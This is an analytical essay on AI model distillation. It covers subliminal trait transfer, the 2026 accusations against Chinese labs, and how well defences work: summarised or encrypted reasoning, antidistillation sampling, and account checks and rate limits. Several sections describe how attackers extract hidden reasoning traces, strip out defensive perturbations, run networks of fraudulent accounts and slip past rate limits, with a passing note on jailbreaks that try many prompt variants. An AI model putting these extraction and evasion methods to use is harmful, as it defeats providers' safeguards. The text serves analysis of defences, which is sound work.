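Filtering the examples may not keep every unwanted trait out of a student. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student can acquire a preference from data unrelated to that preference, an effect they called subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026). They told a teacher in its system prompt that it loved a certain animal, then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They kept only answers made up of correctly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of them. They trained a control student on numbers from a teacher with no such prompt, then asked both students for their favourite animal.

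The researchers found the effect, and it was sometimes very large. When the teacher's prompt was about Donald Trump, a Qwen student named him as its favourite politician in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. A statistical test could hardly distinguish one teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. But the results varied widely. Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on those animals' numbers, and a model from the French company Mistral showed almost no effect. The researchers had to use open models because OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service that Cloud and colleagues used for their main experiments.

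A toy model with two weights shows how this can happen. Its output is the sum of the weights, and its preference for owls equals the second weight. Raising the second weight by 1 produces a teacher whose output is also higher by 1. A student with the original weights is then trained only to match the teacher's output. Both weights contribute equally to that output, so training raises each by a half. The student's preference for owls therefore rises by a half, even though none of the training examples were about owls. If that preference had depended only on a third weight that did not affect the output, it would not have changed.

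Cloud and colleagues proved a general version for students that start from the same weights as the teacher. Let Δ be the change in weights that turned the starting model into the teacher, and let J be the matrix that converts small changes in the weights into changes in the output. For a squared-error loss, a small training step moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The dot product of this movement with Δ is η|JΔ|², which can't be negative, whatever the training data are about. The argument holds only for small changes. It also doesn't strictly cover a teacher that got its trait from a system prompt, since that teacher's weights haven't changed.

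Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, an inexpensive kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The addition's "rank" limits its complexity. In one test, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32, but only to about 10% at rank 512. At rank 32, the share was only 12.9% when the researchers left out the system prompt they had used in training. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA.

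In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's preference by training on its answers, when they trained all the weights of a very small model. It is therefore probably too strong to call the effect an artifact of training only some of the weights. They also tested whether the teacher and student need to share a starting point. When the two models shared one, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control, and the median gain among these was 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and had read their training data in a different order, only 19% of students beat every control, by a median of 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, two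 unrelated families of models.

Someone who trains another company's open model to copy a closed one is in this last position. The copy probably won't pick up hidden traits from number lists, so the closed model's developer can't count on its safety training passing to the copy unnoticed either. Ordinary prose may transmit more, since Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through text that researchers had filtered. The student may not acquire exactly the trait its teacher had. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), which used 30 colour preferences, found that a teacher's preference could also strengthen others in the same cluster.

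### How much did Chinese laboratories copy?

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory accusing the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from American models for distillation. Few dispute that large-scale copying takes place, but the agencies go further and call it the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They also say that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data the company acquired this way.

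Their main argument for this is the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. CNAS similarly argues that it would be a "remarkable strategic error" for competent firms in a highly competitive market to put so much effort into something that didn't benefit them. It also cites an estimate that three Chinese companies' use of Claude came to 150 to 400 billion tokens, and says that even a third of this exceeds R1's fine-tuning set "by orders of magnitude". An even split would give each company 50 to 133 billion tokens, which is 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion in that set, or closer to one order of magnitude. That is still a lot of data, but it is the amount collected, and a company may collect far more than it uses.

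The agencies' account of DeepSeek also has inconsistent dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after the January release of R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but it couldn't have used them to train the original R1.

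DeepSeek, by contrast, says that it trained V3-Base, the model underneath R1, only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add any synthetic text. It concedes that some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. No provider can prevent this kind of copying once customers have posted its model's answers online. DeepSeek then trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning with automatic checks of the answers, and its score on the AIME mathematics test rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek says it used its own V3 to score helpfulness, which a program can't check.

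To show that this didn't depend on leaked reasoning traces, DeepSeek repeated the reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The resulting model solved 22.3% of the AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. This is good evidence that a model can learn to reason without copying a reasoning model, but weaker evidence about R1, because R1 is much larger and has a newer base. The statement about web pages and e-books also doesn't cover everything DeepSeek did to R1 afterwards.

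Public documents leave little doubt that Chinese developers other than DeepSeek train on answers from American models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and AsiaOne published the findings in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training a Qwen model with 72 billion weights. They warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training text in other languages for the company's smaller Qwen models.

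Officials and people close to Chinese developers disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In talks with American officials in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists distillation among several American contributions, including smuggled chips and espionage, and calls its influence "plausibly significant". Hsiao (2026) points out in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent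 American developers now also build products on Chinese open models.

Copying could be both "core" and "one factor among several", since a company may need both good engineers and a good model to copy. CNAS describes an experiment that would settle how much worse the Chinese models would be without American models' answers. Researchers would train the same model twice, once with the copied data and once without. But nobody outside the companies has the base model or the data, and a full-sized run costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Smaller versions are affordable. If researchers ran them at several sizes and the benefit of the copied data shrank steadily as the model being trained got better, that would count against the agencies' claim.

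Benchmark scores don't settle how much of a model's ability was copied. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than on abstract puzzles. This could be because their developers copied the skills that are easy to copy, or because they spent limited resources on the skills that customers pay for. The length of the lag doesn't settle the question either. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on December 3, 2026. A lag of about three months is consistent with fast copying or with a strong laboratory working on its own.

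It would be more revealing if American companies managed to block the copying. If Chinese models then fell further behind in the skills their developers had been asking American models about, but not in others, that would be hard to explain without distillation. However, the US government is tightening its restrictions on chips at the same time, and a chip shortage would probably slow progress in every skill. A clear Chinese lead in some skill would be evidence against distillation, because a model that only imitates another can't get far ahead of it.

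The most direct evidence would be the companies' training records. Investigators could match them against American providers' logs and count how much of the final training set came from Claude or GPT, and at which stage of training it was used. DeepSeek could publish such records for R1, and the American agencies could publish more of what they have, but so far neither has.

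## What is gained by hiding the reasoning or altering the answers?

DeepSeek's student models learned from complete reasoning traces, which DeepSeek had because it owned the teacher. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't show customers their models' full traces, so anyone who distils those models has poorer training data. Researchers have also proposed altering the text that customers see, so that a student learns less from it. Both measures are less effective if the student can make up the loss in some other way.

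### Summaries and encrypted traces

The Frontier Model Forum counts the copying of a model's reasoning among the most urgent forms of unauthorised distillation. When a customer asks a hard question, these companies' APIs return the full final answer but only a summary of the reasoning. If the question is whether 391 is prime, the full reasoning might show the model dividing by 3, 7, 11 and 13, getting a remainder each time, and then finding that 17 × 23 = 391. The summary might contain only the method, trying small primes, and the result, that 17 divides 391. A student model trained on the summary gets the plan without most of the calculations.

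*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) mentions that summaries also reportedly keep sensitive details in the reasoning, such as passwords, from reaching the customer.

The model still needs the full trace when a conversation continues. The travel company's booking assistant may have worked out that a traveller can't change planes in a certain country without a visa, and it needs to account for this when the traveller asks for a cheaper flight. The company's software sends the whole conversation with every new request, so the provider gives it an encrypted copy of the trace to send back too. According to TechTalks' *The silent data leak hidden inside encrypted reasoning traces* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI use authenticated encryption, which prevents customers from reading the trace and lets the provider check that nobody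 has altered it.

In August 2026, researchers showed that outsiders could still recover these traces. The following month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described a large-scale attempt to extract reasoning from its models. OpenAI said that the operators had manipulated their exchanges with the model, and had not broken its encryption or got into its stored conversations.

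### Tying a trace to its conversation

The encryption protected the trace, but customers could still change the conversation around it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that distillers commonly edited earlier parts of a conversation to get Claude to reveal its reasoning. The API now checks that each trace comes back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it, and returns an error if they don't match. Customers can instead have the API remove the affected traces, and the model then answers without them.

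On some models, Anthropic also ties each trace to the account that created it and to linked accounts, such as those in the same organisation. This makes it harder for distillers to move the conversations they have collected to a new account after Anthropic bans the old one. It also protects ordinary customers, because an encrypted trace can contain private information that nobody would notice when sharing the conversation.

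| Claude model | Accounts whose traces are tied to the conversation | Traces also tied to the account? |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | All | Yes |
| Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Those created since August 31, 2026 | Yes |
| Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 | Those created since August 31, 2026 | No |

Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most distillation-related abuse there. On the four models in the lower rows, older accounts can still edit earlier messages, so they are more useful to a distiller than new ones.

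OpenAI made a similar change in GPT-6.2. Its API drops any reasoning that follows an edited message (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). OpenAI also scans the instructions that the model sends to outside software tools, since the model could leak its reasoning there even when the answer doesn't reveal it.

An outsider can still ask a model to explain its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This explanation may differ from the reasoning Claude used, but it can be good training material. A provider can't refuse all such requests, because students and programmers also ask for explanations.

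### How far extraction has fallen

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated in October that the company's new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%, and called this early evidence. A Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens.

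A distiller that had been collecting 100 billion reasoning tokens would be left with 1 billion at the top of this range (a 99% cut) and 10 billion at the bottom (a 90% cut). Ten billion is more than the estimated 6.4 billion in R1's whole fine-tuning set. Anthropic can count only the harvesting it recognises, so the estimate may miss distillers who have learned to look like ordinary customers.

OpenAI published its own results in *Combatting adversarial distillation* on November 20, 2026. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) gives the details in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表*. OpenAI had six attacking models try to extract reasoning, using only the information an outside user would have and adjusting their approach to the target's responses. The table shows their average success rates and how many attempts one success would take at each rate.

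| Reasoning sought | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% | 2, rising to 500 |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% | 4, rising to 111 |

To distill a model using 800,000 traces, the number of examples DeepSeek used for its student models, an outsider would have needed about 3.5 million attempts at a success rate of 22.9%. At 0.9%, they would need about 89 million, which would be slow, expensive and hard to hide.

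In practice, an attacker who found one working method would repeat it until OpenAI noticed, so the company needs to find and block such methods quickly. The comparison is between different models as well as different safeguards, and OpenAI ran the tests itself. But the fall is so large that better protection is by far the most likely explanation.

These figures measure how often outsiders get the exact trace, not how much worse a student model becomes when it learns from summaries and answers instead.

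### Antidistillation sampling

In a February 2026 report on distillation, Anthropic said it was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for copying without making the service worse for legitimate customers. The best-known published method with this aim is antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025. It changes how words are selected for the output of the teacher, the model being copied.

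A language model can often continue a sentence in several acceptable ways, some less useful than others for training a student model. The method favours words that would make a student worse if it trained on them. The provider doesn't have the outsider's student, so it uses a small model of its own as a proxy.

The provider first calculates g, the gradient of the proxy's loss on a task that the provider wants to protect, such as solving maths problems. This gradient is the direction of change in the proxy's weights that increases the loss fastest. Training the proxy on a token y moves its weights in the direction that makes y more probable. If that direction points partly along g, learning y makes the proxy worse at the task.

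Calculating that agreement separately for every token in the vocabulary would be slow. The provider instead moves the proxy's weights a small distance ε along g and sees how much more probable each token becomes:

Δ(y) = [log p(y; θ + εg) − log p(y; θ)] / ε

For small ε, Δ(y) is approximately the agreement between the two directions, and running the two versions of the proxy once gives it for all tokens together. The teacher then picks its next token with a probability proportional to

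exp( log p_T(y)/τ + λΔ(y) )

where p_T(y) is the teacher's own probability for the token, τ is the temperature, which controls how random its choices are, and λ sets the strength of the defence. At λ = 0, the teacher behaves normally.

A made-up example shows the trade-off. In the middle of a sum, the teacher (with τ = 1) gives "add" a probability of 60%, "combine" 39.9% and a nonsense word 0.1%. The words' Δ values are −1, 1 and 2, respectively. With λ at 0.5, the probabilities become about 36%, 64% and 0.3%. The teacher now usually says "combine", and the customer loses nothing. With λ at 5, the nonsense word's probability rises to 27%.

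Results from real models show that altering the answers has a substantial downside. The talk *Antidistillation Sampling* describes a setting in which the teacher model still solved 80% of problems, while the accuracy of student models trained on its text fell from 62% to about 45%. Most of the text looked reasonable, but computer code appeared in the middle of problems about schoolchildren's money. The speaker expected that people could get round the method by filtering the text.

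*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) reports a trade-off of roughly a 40% fall in the student's accuracy for a 20% fall in the teacher's. This is better than the trade-off from simply making the teacher's choices more random, but it would still be bad for a company selling the teacher, because customers would notice that a fifth of the answers it used to get right were now wrong.

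### Attackers who ask twice

Libon and colleagues point out that researchers usually tested these defences against a weak attacker, which asked each question once, kept every reply and trained on the replies without cleaning them up. They propose describing an attacker by three characteristics.

- **The query budget** is how many requests the attacker can make.
- **The data budget** is how many different prompts the attacker has.
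- **The interface** covers what the API lets the attacker send, what the provider does to the reply, and what comes back.

The difference between the two budgets matters because good prompts are often harder to get than more replies. An attacker with 5,000 maths problems and 20,000 requests can ask each question four times and keep the best reply. If the defence has lowered the teacher's accuracy to 80% and its mistakes are independent, at least one of the four replies will be right 99.8% of the time. A paying customer who asks once will get a wrong answer one time in five.

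The interface varies between companies and over time. Some APIs let customers write the opening words of the model's reply, a feature called prefill. Anthropic removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and several providers had already restricted logprobs. A defence that works when the API accepts only a prompt may fail when it also accepts a prefill.

Libon and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling with the models and data from the original experiments, including 5,231 school maths problems. They began with the weakest attacker, who could ask each question only once and had no prefill. The altered replies often contained repetitive passages, and deleting these before training raised the student's accuracy significantly above the original result. The deletion needed no extra requests and no knowledge of how the defence worked. They conclude that any claim about whether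 the defence is effective must specify the attacker.

The DistillGuard benchmark tested nine configurations of defences against an unsophisticated attacker whose student model came from the same family as the teacher. Paraphrasing the teacher's answers barely affected the student. Poisoning the data mostly made the student less fluent in conversation and left its other skills intact. Removing the reasoning lowered the student's mathematics score from 67.8% to 31.4% but had no effect on its programming. A provider that hides its model's reasoning may therefore protect one skill much better than another.

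A student can also adapt to a defence during training. Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, treat distillation as a contest between a teacher that has to remain useful and a student that gives extra weight to the most valuable examples. They found that existing defences did much worse against this student than against one that treated all examples alike. Their own defence, which is simpler to run because it avoids gradients, combines the teacher's predictions with those of a proxy student as the teacher writes, to hold back the outputs that would teach a student most. But those outputs may also be the ones that a customer finds most instructive.

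### Reinforcement learning after distillation

Javaheri and colleagues argue that nearly all of these tests stop too early. A company that distils a rival's model would probably then train its own model with reinforcement learning, much as DeepSeek alternated fine-tuning and reinforcement learning when it built R1. If the reinforcement learning repairs the damage, a test straight after distillation overstates how well a defence works.

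They first compared the two kinds of training on maths problems. Reinforcement learning alone almost always gave a more accurate student than distillation alone, but distillation followed by reinforcement learning did best. They had the resources to test the combination only on models with up to 3 billion weights.

Distillation helps reinforcement learning by giving the student a better chance of producing correct answers to learn from. If a student answers a problem eight times and gets it wrong every time, all eight answers receive the same score, so the student learns nothing from them. A student that solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 0.8% chance of getting it right at least once in eight. If an imperfect copy of the teacher's reasoning raises the student's success rate to one in 20, that chance becomes 34%. Reinforcement learning can then make the successful method more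 common. Consistent with this, Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation did more than reinforcement learning to increase the share of problems their student models could solve given many attempts.

One test of antidistillation sampling used a teacher model with 1.5 billion weights and a student model with 0.5 billion. At the three strengths tested, the defence reduced the teacher's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%.

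| Strength | Fall in the teacher's performance | Student after distillation | Student after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | Worse than an undefended copy | Almost as good |
| Mild | 30% | Worse | Almost as good |
| High | 86% | Worse | Still worse |

Students trained on the low and mild versions also ended up better than a student that had only reinforcement learning, so they had still learned something from the altered text. The high setting did lasting damage, but only because the teacher itself had become terrible. Javaheri and colleagues think a provider would probably not accept even a 10% loss.

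They then tested whether summaries protect a model any better. They gave the teacher's summaries and final answers to a weak open model, the "expander", and had it write out plausible reasoning in full. Filling in the reasoning is much easier than solving the problem. Anyone who knows that 17 divides 391 can fill in the earlier divisions, and it doesn't matter whether the teacher tried them in the same order. They trained the student on this reconstructed reasoning and then with reinforcement learning.

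In the first version of the experiment, the teacher was an open model with 14 billion weights, so the researchers had its real traces for comparison. Each student was a Llama model with 3 billion weights. After distillation, the student trained on reconstructed traces did worse than the one trained on real traces. After reinforcement learning, there was essentially no gap between them on two harder sets of problems, and both beat a student that had skipped distillation. The main comparison leaves out an easier set, because distillers probably want skills for difficult problems. On that set, students trained on reconstructed traces sometimes lost more of their existing ability.

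The researchers repeated this with summaries from three commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. The summaries differed considerably in style, with Claude's the shortest and GPT-5 mini's the longest, so the expander first rewrote them all in the same style. The researchers had also recovered full traces from Claude and GPT-5 mini. After reinforcement learning, students trained on reconstructions performed about as well as those trained on the full traces. The researchers had no full traces from Gemini, so they could only infer that its summaries would reveal as much.

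Javaheri and colleagues conclude that a defence is likely to fail if it reveals enough for someone to reconstruct roughly how the model reasoned. Withholding more would also hurt customers. A mathematician who asks for a proof needs every step, and a distiller can get those steps by asking for the same proof.

The researchers make an exception for defences limited to one subject. Anthropic's safeguards stop Claude Fable 5 from answering questions on cyber security, and this reportedly foiled a rival's attempt to copy the model's skills in that field. The provider gives up some legitimate business in that area, but the rest of the service is unaffected. For everything else, they recommend looking for patterns across many requests.

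### Why OpenAI got a different result

OpenAI found that full reasoning traces taught its student models more than summaries did, even after reinforcement learning. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI had a model about as capable as Astra carry out programming and defensive security tasks. It then trained two copies of the same student, one on the summaries that users see and one on the full traces, and gave both a light round of reinforcement learning. The table shows their scores in per cent on two cyber security tests, with a limit of about 520,000 tokens.

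| Test and stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench, after | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro, before | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | 30.6 | 38.4 |

Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap on SEC-bench Pro from 11.8 points to 7.8, but widened it on ExploitBench from 6.4 to 9.8. On both tests, the student with summaries and reinforcement learning beat the student with full traces and no reinforcement learning. A rival that can't get the traces can therefore still make a lot of progress by training its model further.

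Anthropic's results support the same conclusion as OpenAI's. In *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, the Chinese financial journalist 许 reports that students trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. Students trained on summaries scored 71.8%, so they failed 44% more tasks. Javaheri and colleagues say that Anthropic evaluated an earlier set of students straight after distillation. If it did the same here, further training might have narrowed the gap.

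The size of the students might explain the disagreement, but the direction of its effect isn't obvious. A larger student may learn more from a long, complicated trace, but it may also be better at working out what a summary leaves out. Javaheri and colleagues tested nothing above 3 billion weights in the relevant experiments, so their results don't show which effect is stronger.

The type of task is a more promising explanation. The summary of a maths solution can contain its one important step, and a weak model can fill in the algebra. Someone looking for a flaw in a large program may try dozens of ideas that fail, and each failure may suggest what to try next. A summary will leave most of this out, and an expander that has never seen the program can't reconstruct it. Javaheri and colleagues believe their attack would also work on long tasks of this kind, but they tested only mathematics.

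The amount of training probably matters too. OpenAI describes its reinforcement learning as light, and more of it might have narrowed the gap between the two students. But reinforcement learning uses more computing than any other part of later training, so doing more of it would cost a rival money. Hiding the traces can therefore still slow a rival down, even if its model eventually gets just as good.

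The students also trained on different text. Javaheri and colleagues expanded the summaries into full-length reasoning before training, while OpenAI's student apparently trained on the summaries themselves. A student trained only on short reasoning may learn to reason briefly, which would fit another of OpenAI's results. When the students could use only about 16,000 tokens, the one trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench, against 13.6% for the other. A student that reasons at length would run out of tokens at that limit, while one that reasons briefly would gain little from a limit of 520,000.

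OpenAI could test this by expanding its summaries, retraining the student and continuing reinforcement learning until both students stopped improving. If a gap remained, the traces would contain something that outsiders can't easily replace. OpenAI says it will test other students and training methods. Until then, the evidence suggests that hiding traces makes copying slower and more expensive, mainly for long and difficult tasks, but it gives little reason to expect summaries to stop a rival with plenty of computing power.

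### What customers lose

Preserved thinking breaks software that edits earlier parts of a conversation, and many developers had good reasons to make such edits. A program may replace old messages with a summary when a conversation gets too long or expensive, insert reminders, or change which tools the model can use. Anthropic now offers its own ways to do some of these things without invalidating the traces. Developers who instead have the API drop the traces may pay for many more output tokens, because the model has to work things out again. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's customers face the same problem, along with longer waits and sometimes worse answers.

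The change's one benefit for customers is faster and cheaper requests, because the provider can reuse earlier calculations if the start of a conversation stays the same.

Classifiers that block attempts to extract reasoning also make mistakes. According to 许, Anthropic puts its false-positive rate below 0.1% and, since September 24, 2026, has charged for requests blocked by safeguards that meet that standard. A business with typical traffic that sends 100,000 ordinary requests a day could pay for up to 100 mistaken refusals a day. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI's November report gives no rate of mistaken refusals. Anthropic's own costs are larger. It says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens' worth of traffic from distillers.

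Customers also can't inspect reasoning they pay for. O'Shei objects to this because the reasoning is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. If an agent is about to delete the wrong database, its trace may reveal the mistake several steps earlier, in time to stop it. O'Shei concedes that traces aren't always a reliable account of what a model is doing. A summary may preserve the warning, but the customer has to trust that the provider's summariser hasn't left it out. Providers can still monitor the full traces, but they know less than the customer about which database the agent should delete.

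Altering the answers without telling anyone is harder to defend. A customer whose request fails because of preserved thinking gets an error or can find out which traces the API dropped, but one who gets a deliberately and slightly weakened answer may blame the prompt, the model or bad luck. Libon and colleagues describe a milder case of hidden interference, in which the API added descriptions of made-up tools to some sessions. This came out when the source code for Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, leaked.

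In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 drew a protest over silently weakened answers. A provider could try to limit the harm by weakening answers only for accounts it suspects of distillation, but it would sometimes suspect the wrong ones, which might include a hospital checking drug interactions or a laboratory measuring the model's safety. Unless the provider warned them, these users would not know to complain, and the provider would have trouble finding its mistakes. But distillers could use the same warning to identify which answers to throw away.

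## What do account checks, rate limits and traffic monitoring stop?

An outsider who wants to train a copy of a model on a million of its answers has to send a million requests, each linked to an account, a payment method and a network address. Providers use these details to try to block the outsider before they have collected enough answers to train on. In 2026, several providers described the copying attempts they faced.

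### The campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send Claude over 16 million prompts and collect the answers. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the laboratories broke its regional rules as well as its ban on unauthorised distillation.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it was after | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|
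| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, marks for reinforcement learning, censorship-safe versions of political questions | Shared payment methods, synchronised traffic, metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

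DeepSeek is the best known of the three, but it accounted for about 1% of the exchanges and MiniMax for about four fifths. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic said it had high confidence in all three attributions, but outsiders can't check them without the logs. Anthropic also had a reason to publicise the campaigns, because it used them to argue for tighter export controls on chips. Still, the details are so specific that it seems unlikely to have invented them. After American agencies made similar accusations in September, China's Ministry of Commerce replied that they had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's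 *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The ministry's description of distillation is fair, but it doesn't explain why the technique would require 24,000 fake accounts.

Google also counted over 100,000 requests to its Gemini models in a single distillation campaign, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) dates the six-week attack from April 22 to June 5. It began two months after Anthropic announced new detection tools and stricter account checks.

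On September 30, OpenAI described a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Users copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked the model to decrypt and transcribe it in another. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI first noticed a little suspicious activity on July 1. On July 24 and 25, it saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the same pattern. By July 28, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation, there were 15,000 suspicious users.

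OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of this activity to people working for Moonshot but gave no evidence, and said it was unclear whether all of the activity was connected. It told Johnson that it was withholding further information for security reasons. That may well be true, since explaining how it identified the people responsible would help them avoid the same mistakes next time. But without that information, nobody outside OpenAI can judge the accusation.

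### Why bans don't end a campaign

A laboratory that can't open an account in its own country can buy access from someone who can. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI describe a grey market of resellers, known as "transfer stations", that forward requests to American providers from accounts in permitted countries. Chinese companies also use the developers' own APIs, cloud platforms that host the models, and aggregators, which offer many companies' models through a single account and automatically hide information about who is sending the requests. If a provider blocks one of these routes, the companies' software switches to another. To save money, the companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers.

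Anthropic calls the resellers' networks of accounts "hydra clusters" because a new account replaces each one that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

The mixing helps explain why bans don't put a reseller out of business. The reseller needs a supply of fresh accounts anyway to serve its other customers, many of whom presumably just want to use Claude, so a ban costs it the price of one more account. The laboratory behind the requests may not notice the ban, because it deals with the reseller and never held the account itself.

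Account checks don't apply at all to open-weight models, and the agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled includes one, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

### The arithmetic of rate limits

Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account. Anthropic doesn't say how long the campaigns lasted, but over 90 days that would be about seven requests a day per account, which an ordinary customer can send in a morning.

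Counting tokens doesn't help much. CNAS cites an estimate of 150 to 400 billion tokens. If that covers the same 16 million exchanges, the 24,000 accounts used an average of 70,000 to 185,000 tokens each per day. A customer allowed 150,000 tokens a minute could use even the higher amount in a little over a minute. With a limit of 20 requests a minute per account, the 24,000 accounts could have sent all 16 million requests in 33 minutes.

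Moonshot used its accounts more heavily than the average. It sent 3.4 million of the requests through "hundreds" of accounts, which is at least 3,400 per account, or 38 a day over 90 days. That is still normal for a programmer using a coding agent, which may send dozens of requests to finish one task. The 4,000 users in OpenAI's July campaign sent an average of only two prompts a day each, so any limit low enough to affect them would have made the service unusable.

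A provider can make a campaign harder by combining limits with bans. The number of accounts a distiller needs is

accounts = answers wanted / (daily limit × days before a ban)

For 16 million answers, counting the replacements for banned accounts, this gives:

| Daily limit per account | Accounts last 90 days | Accounts last 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 requests | 180 | 2,300 |
| 100 requests | 1,800 | 23,000 |
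| 10 requests | 18,000 | 230,000 |

If an account costs $10 to set up (an invented price), the distiller pays $1,800 for accounts in the cheapest case and $2.3 million in the most expensive. But the limit of ten requests a day would drive away nearly every business that uses the API. Banning accounts sooner harms honest customers much less, as long as the provider bans the right accounts.

Rate limits also slow distillers down when accounts are scarce. A distiller with 1,000 accounts and 100 requests a day on each needs 160 days to collect 16 million answers. By then there may be a better model to copy. MiniMax's quick switch to the new Claude model suggests that it valued the latest model's answers much more than the old one's.

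A limit may help most by forcing a distiller to use more accounts, any of which can expose the rest. Suppose each account has a one in 1,000 chance of a slip, such as using a staff member's real email address. With 180 accounts, there is a 16% chance of at least one slip. With 1,800 it is 83%, and with 23,000 a slip is practically certain. A slip helps the provider a lot if it can trace the other accounts from that one, but very little otherwise.

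Rate limits do even less against people who want only a few harmful answers. Someone who splits a forbidden project into a dozen innocent questions won't reach the limit. In one kind of jailbreak, someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works, but a limit of 20 requests a minute still allows 300 variations in 15 minutes.

### Linking the accounts

In Anthropic's view, the pattern across many requests distinguishes distillation from normal use. It gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Thousands of businesses might write something similar, but when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow skill, there is little doubt about the purpose.

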